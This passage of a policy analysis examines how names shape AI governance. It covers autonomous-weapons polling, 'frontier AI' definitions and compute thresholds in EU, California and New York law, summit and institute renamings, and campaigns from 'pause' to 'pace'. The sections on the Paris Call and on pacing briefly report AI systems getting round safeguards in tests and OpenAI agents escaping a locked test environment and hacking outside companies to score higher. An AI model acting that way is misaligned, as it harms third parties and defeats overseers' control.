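The campaign's most widely cited polls come from Ipsos. Human Rights Watch commissioned a survey of 18,795 adults in 26 countries in late 2018. The question, printed in Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use* (2019), used the official name, "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Ipsos told respondents that the UN was reviewing the weapons' "strategic, legal and moral implications", that they could attack targets without human intervention, and that they differed from current drones. On average, 61% opposed their use in war and 22% supported it. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that a similar survey of 20,505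 adults in 28 countries two years later again found 61% opposed.

So the campaign could show widespread opposition without using the term "killer robots" in the 2018 question. But when Stop Killer Robots publicized the second survey, it announced that majorities in Russia, Britain, the United States, China and Israel "opposed killer robots". If Carpenter's result holds, the change of wording did not misrepresent what people would have answered, but it did lead readers to imagine a different question from the one asked.

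The Ipsos question may also have encouraged opposition by mentioning that the UN was examining the weapons' moral implications, which could make respondents suspect that something was wrong with the weapons. Opponents then chose their reasons from a list, and 66% chose that the weapons would "cross a moral line", while 45% chose technical failures. These answers seem to support Rosert and Sauer's advice to put human dignity first. But in the 2022 drone experiment, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found only limited evidence that concern for dignity increased opposition, and respondents who explained their choice in their own words often mentioned errors. People may choose a moral reason from a list even if it wasn't the basis for their decision.

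Polls that ask about a ban get higher figures. In October 2019 YouGov polled people in ten European countries for the Stop Killer Robots campaign. The campaign's *New European poll shows public favour banning killer robots* reports that seven in ten wanted their country to support work towards an international ban.

The highest figure comes from an October 2026 poll by Dynata and the Future of Life Institute, in which 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons. Løvold reports similarly strong support in France and Germany. Because the surveys asked about different things, the 94% figure does not show that British opposition to the weapons nearly doubled after the Ipsos polls.

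| Survey | Subject of the question | British answer | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2018 | The use of lethal autonomous weapons systems in war | 54% opposed, 21% in favour | Human Rights Watch |
| Ipsos, 2020 to 2021 | The use of lethal autonomous weapons systems | 56% opposed | Human Rights Watch |
| Academic survey, January 2026 | A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention | Average of 3.89 on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 | A Bavarian research institute |
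| Dynata, October 2026 | A treaty to control the use of AI weapons | 94% in favour | Future of Life Institute |

Someone who wants the British army to have autonomous weapons can still favour a treaty to "control" them, especially if it would also bind Russia. "AI weapons" may also bring to mind more than weapons that choose their own targets. The 94% figure leaves at most 6% for opponents and undecided people, whereas 17% of respondents had no opinion in the second Ipsos survey. The difference may partly reflect how the new poll dealt with undecided people, but a proposal for international control is also much easier to accept than a ban.

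The sponsor wants a treaty. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations, according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026). It published the poll a few weeks before the Review Conference. A sponsor with an interest in the result can choose the question and when to release the answer, though that does not make the poll wrong. The same applies to an American poll by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Rocco, in *New Poll*, reports that 75% agreed that decisions on lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI. The phrase combines Article 36's word "meaningful" with the Pentagon's word "judgment". Because the only alternative offered was leaving everything to AI, people could agree without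 deciding how much judgement was enough.

The academic survey in the table is more useful for comparing subjects. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units with no human involved. The fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain. Respondents may have rated it higher because the question called it a "defense system" and its targets "enemy units". The paper acknowledges that an offensive weapon would probably have met more principled opposition.

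In the survey, moral opposition to lethal autonomy hardly predicted people's attitudes to military AI in general. The best predictor was how beneficial they thought AI was for society. Governments that present the subject as "responsible military use" of AI in general, rather than "autonomous weapons", can expect a more tolerant public, because most of the uses covered by the broader name do not trouble people much. But the survey did not vary the name, so it shows which uses people dislike, not how a broader name would affect their opinion of a particular weapon.

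### Opinion and pressure on governments

Public opposition has not moved the governments that resist a treaty. In the Ipsos survey of 2020 to 2021, 58% of Russians, 55% of Americans and 53% of Israelis opposed autonomous weapons. In October 2026, all three governments voted against the General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. In the 2018 survey, Turkey had the highest opposition of any country, at 78%, but its government resisted a binding instrument in the GGE.

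These comparisons are rough. Ipsos warned that its samples in Russia, Israel and Turkey represented more affluent and better-connected people, and the war in Ukraine may have changed opinions since. Surveys also rarely measure how much people care, so an opponent who would join a demonstration counts the same as one who had never considered the subject before being asked. This matters because a government can safely ignore a view that people hold weakly or seldom think about when they vote.

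Public agreement can lead to little action, as a British petition shows. In the month of the 94% poll, Bailey's petition *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons* asked the government to support a binding treaty. By early November it had 212 signatures, far short of the 10,000 needed for a government response. Most people had probably never heard of the petition, so the count is weak evidence of what they think. But a government looking for signs of public pressure would have found little in it.

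### How to test the name by itself

A better experiment would give respondents the same description of a weapon and the same demand, and randomly vary the weapon's name. The weapon might be a loitering munition that searches a valley for tanks, and the demand a treaty requiring that a person be able to stop it. Each respondent would see it called a "killer robot", an "AI weapon", a "lethal autonomous weapons system" or a "loitering munition". Some respondents should see the name without the description, because headlines seldom explain what it refers to. To detect a difference of five points reliably, a researcher would need about 1,600 people for each name, roughly three times as many as Carpenter had.

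The survey should also ask whether such weapons already exist. If "killer robots" made people more likely to say no, this would support the complaint that the name makes a present problem look like science fiction. The survey could then invite respondents to send a message to their member of parliament, which would test whether a name makes people act and not just agree. To measure attention, a news site could show the same article under different headlines and count how many people opened it.

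For officials, the important question is which text they would accept. Lushenko (2026) shows in *AI, trust, and the war room* that researchers can run experiments on this kind of group. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in AI for strategic decisions. He used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge hypothetical options whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate each feature's effect separately.

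Diplomats and defence ministry lawyers could judge draft treaty paragraphs in the same way. The drafts would vary the list of required measures independently of the term that introduces it, such as "human control" or "good faith human judgement and care". If they accepted the same measures under one term and refused them under another, the term itself would be an obstacle.

Such a study would be hard to carry out. Few people work on these talks, and anyone who attended the GGE's debates would quickly guess the study's purpose. They might also give their government's position instead of their own. Military students and trainee diplomats would be easier to recruit and less attached to particular phrases, but they don't have to follow instructions or defend the result to a minister.

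## Official names for advanced AI in laws, institutes and summits

Governments have also had to name the most capable general-purpose AI models, but they had no single forum like the CCW for doing so. British ministers and American state legislators adopted "frontier AI", while EU lawmakers wrote rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The hosts of four international summits kept changing the title of the series. In 2025 Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes.

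### How "frontier AI" became official

The term "frontier AI" owes much of its success to a white paper of July 2023, whose 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) applied the term to "highly capable foundation models" that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. The dangers included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception.

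"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, uses "frontier AI" for a small group of models that it argues need stricter rules than the rest. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in such models, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and copies can spread quickly. Some of the proposed rules, such as risk assessments, would apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous, so the definition covers models that could be. The paper avoids "general-purpose AI" because EU lawmakers were already using that term for a wider class. It also leaves out narrow systems, such as drug-discovery software that can design poisons, arguing that more targeted laws should cover them.

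Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about risks at the "frontier" of AI.

The meaning had already shifted by then. The Bletchley Declaration described frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and it also included some narrow systems. The white paper had defined the category by danger, but the declaration defined it mainly by comparison with other models. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends "frontier AI" in this comparative sense, as a very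 helpful term for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns against governing only those.

In this case the name came before the policy. Anderljung and colleagues proposed the name together with reporting duties, safety standards and possibly licences, some of which later became law. But governments were already worried about the models behind ChatGPT, and would probably have acted even if the models had been called something else. The new term mattered mainly because it suggested which models the rules should cover.

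### Objections to the word

Gina Helfrich, who works on AI ethics at the University of Edinburgh, argued in a 2024 article, *The harms of terminology*, that people should stop using the term "frontier AI". A frontier, in the American sense, is land that settlers are about to take. Helfrich thinks the word flatters AI companies by casting them as pioneers, makes their advance seem inevitable, and carries over a colonial habit of ignoring the people in the way. She also argues that the term drew policymakers' attention to imagined future abilities and away from the harm that existing AI systems already cause.

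Anderljung and colleagues anticipated part of the second complaint. They called the risks of current systems urgent and said frontier regulation should be only one part of a broader policy. That does not fully answer Helfrich, because a summit or parliament has limited time, and the paper's definition excludes narrow systems however much harm they do. But the EU's AI Act regulates both everyday uses of AI and the most capable models. The charge of flattery is harder to assess. Companies did choose the name for their own trade body, but the name also singles them out for duties that smaller competitors escape.

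The Consumer Federation of America (2025) makes a related complaint about the word "AI". It wants rules that match accurately described harms, because a chatbot for children and a price-setting algorithm need different treatment. "Frontier AI" is narrower than "AI", but it groups models by how advanced they are, which is a poor guide to whom they might harm.

### A number in place of a definition

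Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a law. They wanted a test that developers could apply before training a model, but nobody could reliably predict which models would be dangerous. One option they suggested was a compute threshold, which would cover any model trained with more than a set number of calculations. Their example was 10^26 operations, which they estimated would cost around $100 million or more. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, and companies that can afford them can usually afford lawyers to help them comply with regulation.

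California and New York later adopted the same number. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and an amendment in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

Lawmakers still put some of the requirements in words. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks. California defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The numerical threshold replaces the hardest part of the definition, which is how capable or dangerous a model has to be.

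| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the category | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Frontier model | Frontier model |
| Operations used in training | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Can a developer contest the result? | Yes, by showing that the model poses no systemic risk | No | No |
| Can officials add a model below the number? | Yes | No | No |
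| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Maximum fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the European fines from Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The European name refers to a risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also apply the name to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

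SB 53's requirements also changed in substance when they were renamed. An earlier version of the bill required "safety and security protocols". According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments renamed these "frontier AI frameworks", limited them to large developers and gave smaller ones lighter duties. The legislature noted in the law that the major companies already published such frameworks voluntarily, so the official name mostly described existing industry practice. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability.

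The law's definition of catastrophic risk uses the word "meaningful" without defining it. The definition includes certain cyberattacks and crimes that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if they could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A court might one day have to decide whether an employee who glanced at a log was exercising meaningful oversight, which is similar to the questions the delegations in Geneva have faced.

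### One model under both thresholds

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations. That is five times the EU threshold, so EU law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The company can contest this with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). If the Commission is not convinced, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

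Under California's SB 53, the same model is not a frontier model, because it was trained with only half of the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. Even a rich company would therefore owe no transparency report for it. The same is true under New York's law.

The company then improves the model with reinforcement learning, a form of further training that rewards good answers, and uses another 6 × 10^25 operations. California counts these too:

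5 × 10^25 + 6 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The model is now a frontier model. If the company and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year, it must publish a frontier AI framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. A smaller company must still report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report.

The result may change if a second company does the extra training. SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a person or company that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. The second company has used only 6 × 10^25 operations, so on a literal reading it has produced a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that someone could train an openly released model past the threshold. They suggested minimal rules for releasing models trained with a tenth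 or a hundredth of the threshold computing power.

### What counting operations misses

Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of compute. With better algorithms or data, a model trained below a compute threshold can match an older one above it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested a threshold that falls over time according to a formula, much as American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. None of the three laws has such a formula.

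Developers can also stay below the line through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one to get similar abilities with far less computation. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing power, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. But the final version follows California's definition of a covered model, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports, and that definition has no distillation clause. A training threshold also doesn't count the computation a model uses while working on a task, which can improve its answers considerably.

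The opposite problem is that the threshold covers more and more models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10^25 in late July, days before the Commission gained enforcement powers over these models on 2 August.

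These problems call for opposite changes. Lawmakers worried about efficient models would lower the threshold, while those who want to cover only the leading developers would raise it. The choice depends on whether the law is meant to cover dangerous models, as in the white paper's definition, or the most advanced ones, as in Bletchley's.

California's law tends to focus on the most advanced models. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition so that it covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the legislature responded by raising the threshold to 10^27, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would no longer be covered, though it would be just as dangerous. Legislators noted in the law that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might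 then need more legislation. The annual review is the best example of a name steering later policy, because the word "frontier" determines which models the reviewers look for.

### From "Safety" to "Impact"

The summits are a simpler test, since the series continued while the titles and the texts changed.

| Meeting | Signers of the main text | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
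| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | No | Yes |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Seoul, 16 companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. France then replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the name of the next summit, in Paris, and steered it towards investment, AI in the public interest and sustainability. US Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government objected that the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

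India chose "Impact" for its summit's name and emphasised access to AI for developing countries. Companies made "frontier" commitments there as well, but these were about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. By then "frontier" referred to a group of companies and no longer implied that the subject was danger.

In both cases the host chose the title along with the agenda, so the name reflected a change of priorities that the host had already made. The title also predicts little about who signed. The United States signed at the "Safety" summit, refused at the "Action" summit after a change of president, and signed again at the "Impact" summit. Britain objected to the text of the "Action" declaration. The New Delhi declaration probably drew broad support partly because it relied on voluntary initiatives and required little of its signatories.

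Work on safety continued under the new titles. The international scientific report on AI safety that governments had commissioned at Bletchley came out in full editions shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits. The change of name may still have led ministers and the press to give safety less attention.

### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institutes tested new models, often before release and with the developers' cooperation, but could not order a company to withdraw a model.

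On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. This did narrow its work, but much of its earlier testing had already concerned weapons and hacking, and its chair said security had been the focus from the start. That July it launched a fund for research on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Many researchers would call this a classic safety problem, so the new name did not confine the institute to security in the ordinary sense.

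The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The government made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The centre also gained tasks that suited the new administration, such as assessing foreign AI systems for hidden vulnerabilities and resisting what the government considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. That autumn it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

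In Washington, policy seems to have changed before the name. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, Vance dismissed the emphasis on safety in February, and the renaming came four months later. The order is harder to establish in Britain because the government announced the new name and the new priorities together. There is little sign in either country that the new name caused the policy change, although it showed staff, companies and other governments what political leaders wanted.

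Other governments adapted, and in December 2025 the institutes' international network, whose name had also included "safety", became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members who disagree about which dangers matter can more easily agree on a name that describes methods.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

In September 2026 national leaders again used the words "safety" and "control". The president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They cited recent cases of AI systems getting round safeguards in tests and gaining unauthorised access to real systems, and wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They called for companies to adopt mandatory testing before release, and for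 UN members to explore an international institution that could convene states when models pass certain capability thresholds.

Türkiye's foreign minister signed the leaders' call, although Türkiye had played down the GGE's wording on human control earlier that month. The two positions are compatible because the call is not binding.

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which companies signed alongside governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) and four civil society groups. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to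 the states and left out one company, the Japanese firm Sakana AI.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the discussions.

The wording on outside testing is much weaker than in the September call. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already allows some outside testing could reasonably claim to comply without changing anything. The signers recognise the value of sharing information about incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". For openly released models, developers only acknowledge the risk that users may remove the safeguards.

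Some passages are firmer. Developers commit, without the qualifier "appropriate", to build mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The signers also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Companies usually have to obey such standards anyway, and the promise adds little where none exist. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak.

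Published versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ by a word. The Élysée's version and the Dutch copy list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy leaves it out. Delegations in the GGE could have argued at length over such a difference. Here it remained in the official publications, perhaps because nobody expected to enforce the text.

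The title combined "safety", the word Britain had dropped from its institute's name in 2025, with "security", the word that replaced it. That may have made it easier for Britain to sign, but it did not do the same for the United States, whose institute also works on security. The timing suggests that the name followed policy here too, since several of the governments involved had already called for control of frontier models in September. The companies' presence probably affected the text more than the name did. Five of the nine states on the Dutch list had signed the September call for mandatory testing, but in Paris they accepted testing "where appropriate" in a document that developers were willing to sign.

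## Campaign names for AI risk: extinction, pause, superintelligence, pacing

Campaigners, researchers and company employees have also renamed their cause several times. Since 2023 they have asked for a "pause", warned of "extinction", proposed "red lines", demanded a ban on "superintelligence" and, in July 2026, asked for tools to "pace" AI development. "Extinction" names a danger without specifying a response, while "pause" is a demand on companies. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the warning about extinction but not the call for a pause.

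### Five appeals, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. Its signers asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but no leading company agreed to pause. The proposed pause did not cover AI development in general, a limit that was easy to miss in a debate about "pausing AI".

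Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, released a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. The statement contained no specific demands of them or of any government. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament that September.

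The Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose organisers included the French group CeSIA, followed in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. The organisers gave examples, including lethal autonomous weapons, but left negotiators to choose the lines. Two days after the launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

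In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The statement called for a prohibition on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.

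The fifth appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", came from inside the industry on 28 July 2026. The signers asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signers a few days later, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, described the letter as a request to prepare mechanisms for future coordination. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the tools were for slowing AI if that ever became necessary.

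| Appeal | What the signers wanted | Company heads who signed | What followed from officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training models above GPT-4 | Musk, who launched xAI that July | No moratorium |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Priority for the risk | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | Von der Leyen quoted it |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | An international agreement by the end of 2026 | None of these four | American rejection of global governance |
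| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A conditional ban | None of these four | A bill by two members of Congress in 2026 |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Tools for slowing down later | Amodei | A voluntary accord in September 2026 |

The order of events in the last column does not show that an appeal caused what followed. The closest match between a campaign's word and a legal text is the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill defines the term as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety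 rules, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases. It has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Its definition would also be hard to apply in court. Existing systems already exceed human ability at many mental tasks, so a judge would have to decide how many tasks are enough. The second half of the definition relies on predicting what a system could do, a difficulty that led other lawmakers to use compute thresholds.

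### From "pause" to "pace"

An accident helped bring the milder word, "pacing", into use. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the incident forced the company to pause its own training. OpenAI had therefore already paused, at least briefly, when Altman suggested pacing for everyone, telling a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

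On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the July letter with a demand to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", starting immediately. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), Amodei still considered the 2023 pause letter premature because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or run cyberattacks. He compared studying their risks to learning human psychology from bacteria. Two things had changed since then: AI systems were helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had given them.

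The leaders of three rival companies backed the essay within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Musk ("Dario is right"), then Altman, who agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", then Hassabis, who thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz writes that Musk had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 pause letter. Altman and Hassabis had never endorsed such a pause.

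On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) distinguished pacing AI development from pausing it. Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are large, and safe development is possible. But he argued that the industry should slow down enough to steer the technology. He proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a company with employee-like access), speed limits on AI systems that improve their own successors, and pacing the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) adds that the government could block training or releases, and that a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

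VandeHei and Allen call this wait a "pause", which it is in ordinary English, but it stops much less than the 2023 letter would have. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March. Under a six-month pause, it could not train anything more powerful until September. Under Amodei's proposal, it could start training a successor at once, but could not use the new model to help until between 30 April and 30 May. If older models may help in the meantime, the company loses only the extra speed the new model would have added.

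The word "pace" let competitors agree before they had settled on a speed. An employee could sign the July letter without asking an employer to stop work, and a chief executive could support the September essay while still training models. The word also suits people who see AI as a race, because runners can pace themselves without stopping.

"Pacing" lacks the clear test that "pause" offered. Outsiders with enough access can check whether a company is training a larger model during a pause. To check whether it is pacing itself, they also need to know how fast it would otherwise have gone. If a company planned to release a model in June but releases it in August, it may have slowed down for safety or fallen behind schedule. The July letter also set no condition for when slowing should begin.

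Amodei's November outline restored some of what the word had left out, so the vagueness may have been useful as a first step, much as it was for "meaningful human control". However, the other leaders had endorsed the September version. On the day Amodei published the outline, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman instead proposed a shared limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They warned that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. The leaders of all three companies wanted limits but had not agreed on the same one.

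### The charge of "regulatory capture"

David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, calls pacing regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them against competitors. In September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay, arguing that audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but do not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

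The point about costs is sound, though California and New York already address it in part by sparing smaller developers the heaviest duties. But such exemptions worry AI safety advocates, who point out that people can download small models and strip out their safeguards, so a rule that satisfied Sacks on costs would satisfy the advocates less.

Anthropic also did some of what Sacks had demanded. Amodei reported that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. These steps weaken the accusation of a pure bluff. Sacks could still answer that six weeks is a small sacrifice for a leading company, and that Amodei wants a law to bind everyone else too.

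Critics on the left share the distrust but want more regulation. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had compared independent monitors to banking regulators. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banking regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Noah (2026) likewise thinks in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that Trump is foolish to reject regulation, but would not leave the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI.

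These critics found a real weakness in the word "pace", which does not specify who sets the speed. Amodei partly answers them in his second essay. He would give the government power to block training, and he argues that only a law can ensure that every company complies.

### "Doomerism", "innovation" and the race with China

Opponents of a slowdown also use names, such as "doomerism", which turns a claim about risk into a description of the person making it. The word also conflates exaggerated language with a high estimate of the danger, although someone can express a high estimate in sober terms. In a January 2026 essay, summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei criticised the doomerism of 2023 and 2024 for language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", but also complained that the later talk of opportunity ignored real threats. By September Amodei was listing "doomerism" among the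 accusations against Anthropic.

"Innovation" is a milder term. Few people oppose it, so a rule described as a burden on innovation starts at a disadvantage. People who use the word do not necessarily oppose safety. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said at the White House in September that "trust and innovation are not in conflict", but the Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes him as one of the executives who want to press ahead at full speed.

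The race with China is the most serious counter-argument because it concerns what would happen if the US slowed down. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which Chiang reproduces, says "the AI race is America's to win". If that is the goal, any voluntary delay helps China. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody in China was changing their mind in a similar way.

Amodei accepts much of this. In the September essay, he argues that American companies' lead over Chinese ones limits how much democracies can slow down. If the lead were five months, a six-month halt would use it up, but a 90-day wait would not. The argument for pacing therefore depends on an estimate of China's progress that few people can check, and it weakens whenever a Chinese company catches up. Amodei proposes seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls. The White House has taken a small step toward coordination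 by arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

### Trump's "guardrails" and "Super Intelligence"

The day after Amodei's September essay, Trump rejected a slowdown but said that guardrails could be added (Ingham, *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*, 2026). A day later he was dismissive again, saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). In November he took a softer line, saying that he did not mind guardrails provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Ten days later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

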